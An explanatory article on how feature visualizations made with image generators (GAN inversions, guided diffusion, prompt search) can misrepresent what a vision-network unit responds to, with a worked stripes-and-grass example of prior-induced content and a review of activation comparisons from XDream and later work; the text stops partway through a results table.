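# How faithfully feature visualizations made with image generators show what a unit responds to

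## Units, preferred images and image generators

Feature visualization produces a picture meant to show what one small part of an image-processing neural network responds to. Older methods search for this picture by adjusting its pixels directly. Since 2016, several research groups have instead used a second network, an image generator trained on photographs, to make the picture. Generated pictures look far more natural and are easier to interpret, but they are harder to trust because a realistic detail may come from the generator alone.

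A vision network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. A *unit* is a neuron in a layer, a channel (one detector applied at every position of the image), or a direction in the layer's output picked out by later analysis. For a given image, a unit has a single number, its *activation*. A channel produces a value at every position, and researchers pool these into one. Each unit in the last layer of an image classifier corresponds to a known class, such as "candle" or "bell pepper". Units in earlier layers have no labels, and researchers usually make feature visualizations to find out what raises their activation. Directions have become popular because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. For example, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies the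 vision model DINOv3 using a variant of the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's output in terms of a dictionary of features, each ideally representing one concept.

The idea of a preferred image comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call such images the cell's preferred stimuli. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, applies the term to artificial units. "Preferred" means only that the activation is high. A preferred image therefore shows only the high end of a unit's *selectivity*, the way its activation varies over all images.

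### Searching a dataset and climbing a gradient

The simplest way to find preferred images is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activation, often the top nine. These *natural exemplars* are real images, and a researcher can also look at photographs that activate the unit weakly or moderately. But Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, list several drawbacks. The search needs photographs similar to the network's training data, which may not be available. The most informative image may not exist in any collection. A photograph also contains many things at once, so if a unit responds to a lawn mower on grass, nobody can tell from the photograph whether the grass matters. Zhou and colleagues add that any cutoff for "strongly activating" tends to gather images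 that only just pass it, so a small shift in the cutoff can swap many of them for others.

The alternative is to make the image from scratch. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues posed this in 2009 as *activation maximization*: find the image $x$ that makes the unit's activation $a(x)$ as large as possible. Networks are differentiable, so one can compute how a small change to each pixel would change the activation. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly moves every pixel a little way in the direction that helps:

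$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size. The method is the same as the one used to train a network, except that it changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses this rule. The rule guarantees only a local maximum, an image that no small change improves. It also doesn't limit the activation of other units. An image synthesized for the "hartebeest" unit is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike, and the target unit may not even have the highest activation in its layer.

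### Noise, and the range of remedies

Run as written, the rule mostly produces noise. The 2019 survey shows an image synthesized this way for the "bell pepper" unit of CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier. The image looks like coloured static, but the network classifies it as a bell pepper. This happens partly because nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like nothing, some of them activate the unit strongly, and the rule contains no term that favours photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, point to a more specific cause in the architecture. Many networks shrink the image as it passes through, using strided convolutions (which skip positions) or pooling (which merges neighbouring ones). The gradient travelling back through such a layer reaches the pixels unevenly, in a checkerboard pattern, and every step of the search adds some of that pattern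 to the image. Olah and colleagues do not claim to understand these patterns fully, and they report that with enough steps some of what the unit detects does tend to appear, though obscured by the noise.

Every usable method constrains the search somehow, and Olah and colleagues order the constraints by strength. Their scale runs from no constraint at all to dataset examples, where the search can return only existing photographs. They place three families of constraints in between.

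Frequency penalization, the mildest family, reduces noise by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. Real edges are high-frequency too, so the penalty weakens them along with the noise. Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns which survive small movements build up. In their own pictures, made without a generator, Olah and colleagues jitter the image by up to 16 pixels, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and scale it by up to 5 percent. They also search over spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of raw pixels. This seems to reduce the noise further, though they could not settle whether it constrains the result or merely speeds up the search. MACO, a stricter related method, holds the strength of each frequency fixed and searches only over phase, which determines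 where the waves line up. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO and credits it with keeping images within the natural distribution. That seems generous, because fixed strengths can rule out an excess of fine noise but do not constrain how the picture is arranged.

Learned priors are the strongest of the three. They use a second model, trained on real images, to guide the search toward realistic images. This model may be a generator whose input the search adjusts, or a model that estimates how to change the current image to make it more probable. Below, *generator prior* means any trained image generator that restricts or biases the search in this way. A generator can also guide the search more weakly by supplying its starting point. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualizes features inside a diffusion model, has that model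 generate a plausible starting image and then optimizes from there, arguing that the search will still settle at a nearby interpretable maximum. The paper acknowledges that constraining the search with a generator throughout gives stronger guarantees.

The kind of error to expect depends on how strongly the image is constrained. A weakly constrained image contains little that the gradient did not put there, but it may show how the unit behaves on inputs that no camera would produce. A strongly constrained image looks like something the network might actually receive, but it has the same problem as the lawn mower example, because things that appear together in photographs will appear together in the image whether or not the unit responds to both.

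The 2019 survey puts most of this range into one update rule, written for a unit $y$ in a classifier:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

The first term moves the image towards one that makes this unit the most active in its layer. The second moves it towards images that are probable regardless of the unit, and the third adds random noise for variety. With $\epsilon_2 = 0$, the rule produces static. Blurring and pixel penalties are crude, hand-written versions of $p(x)$, which a learned prior replaces with a version fitted to data.

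### The deep generator network method of 2016

Hand-written priors improve texture more than composition. An image made with them for "bell pepper" tends to show several scattered, shiny green fragments instead of one pepper. The network may have learned only the fragments, or they may be a by-product of changing pixels one by one, since adding another fragment easily raises the activation. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues produced images of whole objects by searching outside pixel space.

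Their generator came from *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016). CaffeNet turns a photograph into 4,096 numbers at its sixth layer, fc6, and Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a network $G$ to reconstruct the photograph from those numbers. They trained $G$ to match the original pixel by pixel, to produce an image with similar features when fed into a classifier, and to fool a discriminator, a network trained at the same time to tell generated images from real ones. Training on pixel differences alone gives over-smoothed pictures, because $G$ minimizes its error by averaging all the photographs that could have produced the same numbers. Without the discriminator, the results are very noisy. The method still works well without the pixel term, but training is less stable and artifacts appear at the borders.

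With $G$ finished and frozen, the search for a unit's preferred image runs like this:

1. Feed a code $y$, a list of 4,096 numbers, into $G$ to get an image $G(y)$.
2. Feed that image into the network under study and read off the activation of the chosen unit $h$.
3. Carry the gradient back from $h$ through the network to the image, and on through $G$ to the code.
4. Adjust the code slightly and repeat.

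Formally, the method looks for

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \big( \Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \big)$$

where $\Phi_h(G(y))$ is the unit's activation for the generated image and the second term is a penalty on large codes, with $\lambda = 0.005$. The search can only ever return an image that $G$ is able to draw, and the set of all such images is the *range of the generator*.

The penalty alone does not keep the code plausible, because $G$ was trained on codes of real photographs and its training provides no measure of how plausible a new code is. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran validation photographs through CaffeNet, recorded how each fc6 neuron's output varied, and clipped the matching entry of the code to lie between zero and three standard deviations. The lower limit is zero because fc6 outputs are never negative. They call the clipping "a primitive prior on the code space"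 and say it improves the images substantially. Clipping treats each entry separately, so it cannot exclude a combination of individually normal values that no photograph would produce.

The group also based its other choices on appearance. They tried generators that invert layers 3, 5, 6 and 7 and kept the one for layer 6 (fc6) because its pictures looked best. Codes from the convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, probably because each number in those codes affects only a small patch of the image. To set the penalty weight, number of steps and step size, they report running a random search and keeping the settings that produced the highest-quality images. They also found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its picture was. The published images were therefore selected for their appearance, which does not indicate how strongly they activate the unit.

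### Steering a diffusion model, and searching for words

Most recent work uses diffusion models, which are trained to predict the random noise mixed into real images. A trained model can start from pure noise and remove it over a few dozen steps to produce a picture. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also take in an encoded caption at every step. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use a sampler that adds no randomness after the start, so the starting noise and the encoded text fully determine the picture. They run the whole process, measure the unit's activation on the result, and send the gradient back through every denoising step to adjust both the noise and the text encoding, which may stop corresponding to anything expressible in words. The starting point matters because the search is again local. To choose it, they find the training photographs that most activate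 the unit, have a vision-language model list the objects in them, and generate images of each object with Stable Diffusion. The object whose images activate the unit most on average supplies the first caption.

A more common form of steering, classifier guidance, leaves the starting noise alone and adds a gradient at each denoising step. In the ideal case, the pictures would be draws from what statisticians call a tilted distribution,

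$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images, $s(x)$ the unit's activation, $\beta$ the strength of the steering and $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. At $\beta = 0$ the unit has no influence and the pictures are generic; as $\beta$ grows, strongly activating images dominate. Zhou and colleagues, who steer a diffusion model with the activation of a sparse-autoencoder feature, prove that among all distributions reaching a given average activation this one stays closest to $p$, in the sense of Kullback–Leibler divergence. Practice is looser. *REPA-G* (2026) points out that classifier guidance in general does not sample exactly from the tilted distribution and does so only under extra assumptions about the model.

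Prompt search leaves the drawing process alone and varies only the text. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a sentence containing blanks, which the language model BERT fills in, and Stable Diffusion draws the result. The method then carries the unit's gradient back through these steps to a small set of trainable vectors that influence which words BERT picks. An earlier method, DiffExplainer, optimized "soft" prompts, vectors that need not correspond to words. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses no gradients. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model then uses the list of scores to propose the next concept, for ten rounds by default. In prompt search, the unit influences the picture only through the choice of words.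 Everything the words leave open comes from elsewhere, and in *LINE* the prompt template specifies a realistic photo with a randomly drawn camera angle and lighting. Zhou and colleagues call text an information bottleneck for this reason. Augustin and colleagues had made the related objection that finding a prompt that captures what a neuron responds to is as hard as the original problem.

### Neurons or prior

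One of the original arguments for synthesis was that it would settle cases like the lawn mower. Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that if an image built from nothing to excite the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit has learned to detect grass. That inference is fairly direct with a pixel search, but weaker with a generator, which also learned from ImageNet, where lawn mowers stand on grass, and so might add grass even if the unit doesn't respond to it. The group also concluded from its coherent, well-composed pictures that classifiers capture the global structure of objects, contrary to an earlier suggestion that they often learn only telling colours and textures, but this doesn't follow if the composition came from $G$.

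The 2016 paper asked in a section heading whether the synthesized images teach us "what the neurons prefer or what the prior prefers," and tried to answer the question using networks trained on deliberately altered photographs. In 2017, Olah and colleagues raised the same doubt about learned priors in general. The 2019 survey, whose three authors had all worked on the generator method, warned that a more powerful prior may bring a higher risk of misleading pictures.

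## What it means for a generated image to be faithful

An explanation of a neural network can be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reaches its output. One of the paper's examples is a system that learns from explanations written by people to explain a model's decisions. The system's explanations will sound plausible, but they aren't guaranteed to be faithful. Similarly, an image generator trained on photographs tends to produce pictures that look like photographs, whichever unit guides it.

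A feature visualization is faithful to the degree that what it shows is there because of the unit's selectivity. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that faithfulness comes in degrees, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view for verbal descriptions of language models. The view also suits images, since an image can be faithful about the stripes on an animal but not about the field behind it.

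### Realism, activation and ease of interpretation

A generated image is realistic if it resembles photographs, regardless of how the unit responds to it. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), who introduced MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, caution that a realistic image need not explain the network well. An informative image may have to depart from the statistics of natural photographs, for instance to expose a spurious feature. Working without a generator on the vision transformer FlexiViT, they removed MACO's transparency mask, random cropping and added noise, one after another. The activation of the class units rose from 5.1 to 11.7, while the images moved away from real ImageNet photographs on both of the paper's realism measures. Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same tension with a diffusion model, whose images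 moved further from unsteered ones the more strongly it was steered towards one feature.

Zhou and colleagues define a set of pictures as faithful if it activates the unit to a required level. This is better treated as a minimum requirement. A picture has to activate the unit to show what excites it, but it may also contain a great deal that has no effect on the unit.

Ease of interpretation is also separate from faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues had raters judge how clearly four pictures share a concept. Pictures with the same grassy background could score well on this measure whether or not the unit responds to grass. A picture that is easy to interpret can also do more harm when it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending and believes the explanation that comes with it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation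 may be the worst case.

### Hiding and inventing

A generated image can be unfaithful in two ways. It can leave out something the unit responds to, or it can include something the unit ignores, meaning that replacing it with something else would not change the activation.

A visualization can hide most of what a unit responds to even when it is made without a generator. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues optimized a single image for a unit in GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier. The image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimized several images at once, with an added term that pushed them to differ. Some of these had no eyes and one had edges curving upwards, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose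 surface resembled dog fur.

A search for the highest activation can also miss what excites the unit moderately. Zhou and colleagues found an example when they applied their diffusion method to a feature of DINOv3. At lower activations, the images showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, often without a visible ball. At high activations, the images always contained a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the high-activation images would not learn that the feature also responds to the court.

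Generating more pictures helps reveal features that the unit responds to but a single picture leaves out. It does little to identify irrelevant details, because a thousand pictures from the same generator can all include the same irrelevant grass. Repainting the grass and measuring the unit again directly tests whether the grass matters. This test works for any detail an observer suspects, provided that the repainting doesn't disturb the unit in some other way. It can't find missing features, because they aren't in the picture to repaint.

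### The distribution closest to the prior

It is easier to work out how much a generator contributes to a set of images than to a single image. Zhou and colleagues give the mathematics. Let $x$ be an image, $p(x)$ its probability under the prior, and $s(x)$ the unit's activation for it. We want to draw the visualizations from a new distribution $q$ that is as close to $p$ as possible while having a mean activation of at least $m$, a level we choose. We measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is the average of $\log q(x) - \log p(x)$ over images drawn from $q$. We write $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}$ for an average over such images. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, grows as $q$ gives more probability to images that are rare under $p$, and is infinite if $q$ gives any probability to images that have zero probability under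 $p$.

The solution is the tilted distribution from the previous section,

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[e^{\beta s(x)}\right]$$

It multiplies the prior probability of each image $x$ by $e^{\beta s(x)}$, with $\beta \geq 0$, and divides by $Z(\beta)$, the average multiplier under the prior.

To see why nothing does better, take any competing distribution $q$ and measure its divergence from $q_\beta$, which cannot be negative. Since $\log q_\beta(x) = \log p(x) + \beta s(x) - \log Z(\beta)$, this gives

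$$0 \leq \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[s(x)] + \log Z(\beta)$$

If $q$ meets the requirement, its mean activation is at least $m$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \geq \beta m - \log Z(\beta)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $q$, so it is a lower bound for every $q$ we are comparing. If we choose the $\beta$ at which $q_\beta$ has mean activation exactly $m$, both inequalities become equalities for $q = q_\beta$, so the tilted distribution attains the bound. No other distribution does, because every other distribution has a nonzero divergence from $q_\beta$.

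The right $\beta$ is easy to find in principle. The mean activation under $q_\beta$ changes with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of $s$ under $q_\beta$. Variance is never negative, so the mean never decreases as $\beta$ rises, and one can adjust $\beta$ until the mean reaches $m$. If the mean under the prior $p$ already reaches $m$, then $\beta$ is zero and $q$ equals $p$.

Two images with the same activation get the same multiplier, so their relative frequency is the same under $q$ as under $p$. The unit's response therefore affects how often each level of activation occurs, but the mixture of images within a level depends only on the prior.

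### Stripes and grass

Suppose stripes occur in 10% of images. Grass occurs in 90% of the striped images and 30% of the others, so it occurs in 36% of all images. The unit's score is 3 for striped images and 0 for all others, whether or not they contain grass. With $\beta = 1$, every striped image gets a multiplier of $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and every other image gets a multiplier of 1.

| Image | Activation | Share under the prior | Share after tilting, β = 1 |
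|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and grass | 3 | 9% | 62% |
| Stripes, no grass | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| Grass, no stripes | 0 | 27% | 9% |
| Neither | 0 | 63% | 22% |

The share of images with stripes has risen from 10% to 69%, as it should, and the mean activation has risen from 0.3 to 2.07. But the share with grass has also risen, from 36% to 71%, even though the unit doesn't respond to grass. Stronger steering makes this error worse. At $\beta = 2$, nearly all the images have stripes and 89% contain grass. As $\beta$ grows further, the share with grass approaches 90%, which is its share among striped images in the prior.

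The extra grass comes from keeping the pictures close to the prior, not from a sampling error. A different set of pictures, also 69% striped, could have grass in 36% of the striped pictures and 36% of the plain ones. Its mean activation would be the same, but its divergence from the prior would be 1.60 instead of 1.00, because the prior contains so few striped things without grass.

If the prior instead puts grass in 30% of images whether or not they have stripes, and the unit is unchanged, stripes still rise from 10% to 69%, but grass stays at 30% however large $\beta$ gets.

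The same formula explains how the prior can hide something the unit responds to. Suppose the unit scores 10 for a checkerboard, far more than for stripes, but the prior gives checkerboards a probability of zero. Zero times $e^{10\beta}$ is zero, so no checkerboard ever appears, and the unit appears to detect only stripes. If one image in a million were a checkerboard instead, under 1% of the pictures would show one at $\beta = 1$ and about 92% at $\beta = 2$. The 2016 generator method gives zero probability to every image outside the generator's range.

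### Changing the unit, changing the prior

The formula has two ingredients, $p$ and $s$, and an experimenter can hold either one fixed while varying the other.

If the prior stays fixed while the unit changes, anything that appears in the images for every unit, such as a centred object or soft daylight, most likely comes from the prior. A more extreme test is to randomize the network's weights. An explanation method whose output stays the same when the weights are random explains nothing about the model, according to a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues cited in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

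This comparison catches a generator that ignores the unit, but it can wrongly attribute the grass to the unit. If we replace the stripe unit with one that detects dots, and dots are unrelated to grass, the share of grass falls from 71% to 36%. The drop makes it look as if the stripe unit responds to grass, though neither unit does. The comparison becomes informative when the two units are known to differ only in the relevant respect. If a second stripe unit also adds 1 to its score for grass, its share of grass at $\beta = 1$ is 87%, against 71% for the first unit, and the difference in selectivity causes the gap. Nobody knows in advance how units found in an ordinary trained network differ, so an experimenter usually has to create the difference by training.

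Changing the prior while keeping the unit fixed tests whether the grass comes from the prior. In the example, the stripes remained after the change and grass appeared less often. Two generators trained on similar photographs will have learned the same association between stripes and grass, so both will misleadingly add grass. If the new prior cannot draw stripes at all, they will disappear even though the unit responds to them. The ideal replacement can draw every combination, including stripes without grass, and differs from the original only in how often stripes and grass occur together. Detecting features that the original prior hid requires a prior that can draw things the original could not.

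Zhou and colleagues changed the prior by replacing a diffusion model trained on ImageNet with one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces. One automatic measure of picture quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the pictures and that explanations hold relative to the chosen prior. That is reasonable, but they weren't looking for invented content. Finding it would require knowing which contents stayed in the pictures after the swap, which quality scores don't show.

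Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that, perhaps unintentionally, changes the prior while holding the unit fixed. They steered the diffusion model with both a DINOv3 feature and a measure of how well the picture matched a written description of a great white shark. Mathematically, steering toward the description can be treated as part of the prior $p$. Across four pictures, the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18 while the match to the description rose about tenfold and the contents changed drastically. They present this as a warning against mixing outside goals into a visualization, but it also shows that one feature's activation determines little of what a picture contains.

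### Four positions

In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues concluded that their pictures "closely reflect the features learned by neurons". To support this, they kept the generator the same and visualized units trained on cut-up, recoloured or blurred photographs, and the pictures changed to match. A fixed prior can't explain a difference between two units' pictures, so this is good evidence that the picture depends on the unit. It supports their more modest claim that such properties do not come exclusively from the prior. It doesn't show that the pictures "closely reflect" the features, because scenery that is only correlated with what a unit responds to also changes when the unit changes.

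A year later, *Feature Visualization* claims only that with a learned prior it "may be unclear" which parts of an image came from the prior and which from the network being visualized. Olah and colleagues also observed that the better the model of real images, the more the search resembles picking photographs from a dataset. A strong prior therefore brings back the lawn mower problem, as the stripes example shows.

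Fel and colleagues write in their introduction that it is "impossible to disentangle" the contributions of the network and the generator, though later in the paper they say only that it is difficult. By contrast, they call frequency penalties and random transformations faithful because, they argue, these depend only on the model under study.

Zhou and colleagues instead set out to explain how a unit's activation reshapes the distribution of natural images. They argue that natural images are the right reference because people can inspect them directly and because the network learned from them. On this view, the tilted distribution is right to include grass, because photographs that excite the stripe unit do tend to contain it. The distribution is a good guide to which photographs will excite the unit but a bad guide to what would happen if the grass were gone, which is the question that faithfulness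 to the unit's selectivity is about. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can favour natural-looking content and miss "non-natural but model-relevant evidence", which is a form of hiding.

### Whether the two contributions can be separated

Fel and colleagues are right about finished pictures. Another unit might score 4.1 for stripes on grass, 1.05 for stripes without grass, and 0 otherwise, so it responds strongly to grass, at least behind stripes. Under the prior in which grass occurs in 30% of images, with or without stripes, the resulting shares are exactly those in the right-hand column of the table. Given suitable priors, a unit that ignores grass and a unit that depends on it can therefore produce pictures in the same proportions, and the pictures alone can't show which unit produced them.

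One further experiment, visualizing both units through the same prior, would be enough to separate the unit's influence from the prior's. With the original prior, the pictures show 71% grass for the unit that ignores grass and about 90% for the other. The claim that the two influences "cannot be disentangled" is therefore wrong about the method, because researchers can vary both the unit and the prior, and can also run the network on any image.

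A property can be more common in steered pictures than in unsteered ones from the same generator even if the unit doesn't respond to it. In the example, grass doubled although the unit responds to stripes. Ruling out grass requires comparing only striped pictures, where the share of grass is 90% both before and after steering. But someone must first have guessed that stripes matter, and real pictures have far more than two properties.

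The unit's preferences can be separated from the prior's influence to some degree, but only for properties that someone has thought to count. It is harder to find out what a prior hides. A new prior can reveal something that the old one ruled out, but no finite collection of priors can show that nothing remains hidden.

### Hand-made regularizers are priors too

Generators and hand-made constraints differ less than Fel and colleagues suggest. A typical search without a generator maximizes $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $R$ penalizes something undesirable, such as differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Zhou and colleagues point out that the resulting image is also the most probable one under a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)}$. This is the tilted distribution with $\beta = 1$ and a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. The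 researcher chooses the penalty, so some features of the image come from the penalty rather than the network. Penalizing pixel differences, for example, makes images too smooth and hides any response to fine detail. The search also returns only the most probable image, which in high dimensions can be very unlike a typical sample.

MACO sets the strength of each frequency to its average over natural images, such as those in ImageNet, so its constraint depends on data as well as on the network. Its random crops keep about a quarter of the image on average. This presumably favours patterns that still excite the unit when most of the image is missing, and works against units that respond to an overall arrangement. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report that the term they used to make images differ from one another sometimes caused unrelated eyes to appear.

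Hand-made priors differ from generators in what they can add to an image. A smoothness penalty contains no information about which objects occur together, so it can't put grass behind stripes. If grass appears in an image made with one, it more likely came from the network being visualized, though a quirk of the search may have produced it. A generator has learned thousands of such associations, and anyone using one has to rule them out case by case.

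## How strongly generated images drive a unit

To show faithfully what a unit responds to, a generated image must at least activate the unit strongly. This activation is easy to measure because it can be read directly from the network. Interpreting it takes more care, and one limit on it applies to any network and any generator.

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all images of a given size, $R$ the range of the generator, and $D$ a dataset of photographs. The maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over the whole set, so

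$$\max_{x \in R} a(x) \leq \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} a(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{x \in D} a(x) \leq \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} a(x)$$

No such rule holds between generated images and the dataset's photographs. The generator may be unable to reproduce the photograph that drives the unit most strongly, but it can also produce many images that the dataset lacks.

In practice, nobody knows the true maxima. A published activation is the best value that some search found, and the search may have stopped well short. Suppose a search through the generator's codes misses the maximum over $R$ by $e_R$, and a search through pixels misses the maximum over $\mathcal{X}$ by $e_{\mathcal{X}}$. The generated image then has the higher measured activation whenever

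$$e_{\mathcal{X}} - e_R > \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} a(x) - \max_{x \in R} a(x)$$

Restricting a search to images from a generator can lower the maximum activation available. The generator search still reaches a higher activation than a pixel search if the pixel search falls further short of its own maximum, by more than the activation lost to the restriction. This can easily happen, because a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values to adjust, while a code for the 2016 generator has 4,096. The higher activation would then reflect a difference between the two searches, and wouldn't show that the unit responds more strongly to natural-looking images.

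### A search without gradients

The largest set of measurements comes from XDream, a search method designed for neuroscience that Xiao and Kreiman (2019) describe in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*. XDream needs only the activation for each image shown, while backpropagation requires a network's weights, which nobody can read out of a living brain. Xiao and Kreiman tested it on artificial networks because these allow far more measurements than an animal does.

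XDream uses the same fc6 generator as the 2016 method but replaces the gradient with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 20 random codes, generates an image from each and records the unit's activation. Codes whose images activate the unit strongly are more likely to become parents. Each new code takes half of its entries from one parent and half from the other, and random noise then alters half of the entries. After 500 generations, or 10,000 images, Xiao and Kreiman keep the best image of the last generation.

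Xiao and Kreiman ran this search on 100 units in each of four layers in seven networks, except in one layer that has only 98 units. Six of the networks, CaffeNet, two ResNets and three members of the Inception family, were trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The seventh, PlacesCNN, has CaffeNet's architecture but was trained on photographs of scenes. All seven designs date from 2017 or earlier. For comparison, they also computed every unit's activation for all 1,431,167 images in their copy of ImageNet.

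For example, CaffeNet's output unit for "goldfish" has an activation of 40.55 for the best photograph, which shows a goldfish, and 72.42 for the image from XDream. The XDream image's *relative activation* is the second number divided by the first, or 1.79. Xiao and Kreiman call any image with a relative activation above 1 a super stimulus.

The ratio depends heavily on the dataset. The best of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs reached only 30.67, which would give the same synthesized image a ratio of 2.36. Xiao and Kreiman found that the best activation among random photographs grows roughly with the logarithm of their number. If the goldfish unit's best photograph kept improving at the rate seen between 10,000 and 1.4 million photographs, matching the synthesized image would take about ten trillion. This estimate is crude because it extends a line through two points, but it suggests that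 the synthesized image is unlikely to be simply a good goldfish picture missing from ImageNet.

The ratio also depends on the activation scale's zero point. Adding 100 to every output unit of CaffeNet would leave its class probabilities unchanged, but the goldfish unit's relative activation would fall from 1.79 to 1.23. The ratio doesn't correct for contrast either. A unit often responds more to a high-contrast version of an image than to a faint one, so contrast may account for some of the gain.

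With those cautions, the results are strong. The journal version of *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) reports that optimized images activated units significantly more than the best ImageNet photograph did in 26 of the 28 layers. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where the optimized images did not reliably beat even the best of 10,000 random photographs. Late layers in every network, and middle layers in most, reached higher relative activations than early and output layers. The generator was trained on ImageNet but also worked on PlacesCNN.

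The advantage in convolutional layers may come partly from how Xiao and Kreiman compared the images. They recorded each channel only at the centre of the image, where a channel in an early layer responds to just a small patch. They therefore tested only one of the many patches in each photograph, while the search could design that patch freely. Using the position with the strongest response in each photograph would probably raise the photographs' maximum and lower the ratio.

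### Eight generators and raw pixels

The fc6 generator belongs to a family of eight, one for each layer of CaffeNet. Xiao and Kreiman ran XDream with each of the eight and also without a generator, in which case the genetic algorithm changed pixel values directly. The target units came from three layers of CaffeNet and the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2.

Generators built on the fourth convolutional layer or later reached about equally high activations, though the one built on the output layer was slightly worse. Generators built on earlier layers reached lower activations. Optimizing raw pixels without a generator did poorly on most targets, but it did as well as the generators on units in conv2, an early layer of CaffeNet. Xiao and Kreiman take this as a sign that what these units respond to is relatively easy to find.

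Every image a generator can draw is also an arrangement of pixels, so the pixel search's failure to find equally good images cannot mean that the units respond more strongly to what generators draw. Ten thousand activations are very few for setting more than 100,000 values one by one. The result therefore doesn't apply to ordinary feature visualization without a generator, which uses gradients to improve every pixel at once.

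In the journal version, Xiao and Kreiman compare the genetic algorithm with two other searches that also work without backpropagation. Both estimate a gradient by testing many small random changes to a code. These searches found weaker images than the genetic algorithm did for CaffeNet's conv2 and conv4 layers, but stronger ones for fc6 and the output layer. All three searched the same generator, so the genetic algorithm must have missed stronger images that the generator could produce for the late layers. The 72.42 for the goldfish unit is therefore a lower bound on how strongly the generator's images can drive it.

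Varying the starting point supports the same conclusion. Xiao and Kreiman started searches from the 20 photographs that activated a unit most, from 20 in the middle of the ranking, or from the 20 at the bottom. Better starting photographs made no significant difference in conv2. In the output layer, each step up, from bottom to middle and from middle to top, raised the median relative activation by about 0.35 when CaffeNet's fc6 output was used to convert the photographs into codes. With a conversion that matched pixels instead, the gain was only about 0.06.

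XDream was also tested on a problem with a known answer, in which the unit was replaced with a score for how closely an image matched a chosen target. In most cases, the search found something resembling the target. Searching for a unit's preferred images is likely to be harder, because this score improves steadily as images get closer to one target, while a unit's response may have many separate peaks.

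A generator provides a space that is easy to search. Xiao and Kreiman suggest this is because these generators work from the features of a convolutional network, so the activation of a unit in a similar network may change in a simple way as the code changes. But an efficient search doesn't show which parts of the resulting picture the unit responds to.

### Diffusion images and matched activations

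Searching also raises activation with diffusion models. Augustin and colleagues found that images generated from a plain prompt naming a likely object activate units weakly, even when optimized images activate the same units strongly. A "feature attack", which alters pixels directly, reached higher activations than their diffusion images, but its results looked artificial. In this comparison, the measured activations rank the two methods in the same order as their true maxima.

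The most recent comparison, by Zhou and colleagues, covers features of DINOv3, a much newer network than those used for XDream. It includes their own guided diffusion method, the prompt search method DiffExplainer, and MACO, which works without a generator.

| Method | Feature 9863 | Feature 4831 | 100 random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 14.65 | 16.58 | 16.51 |
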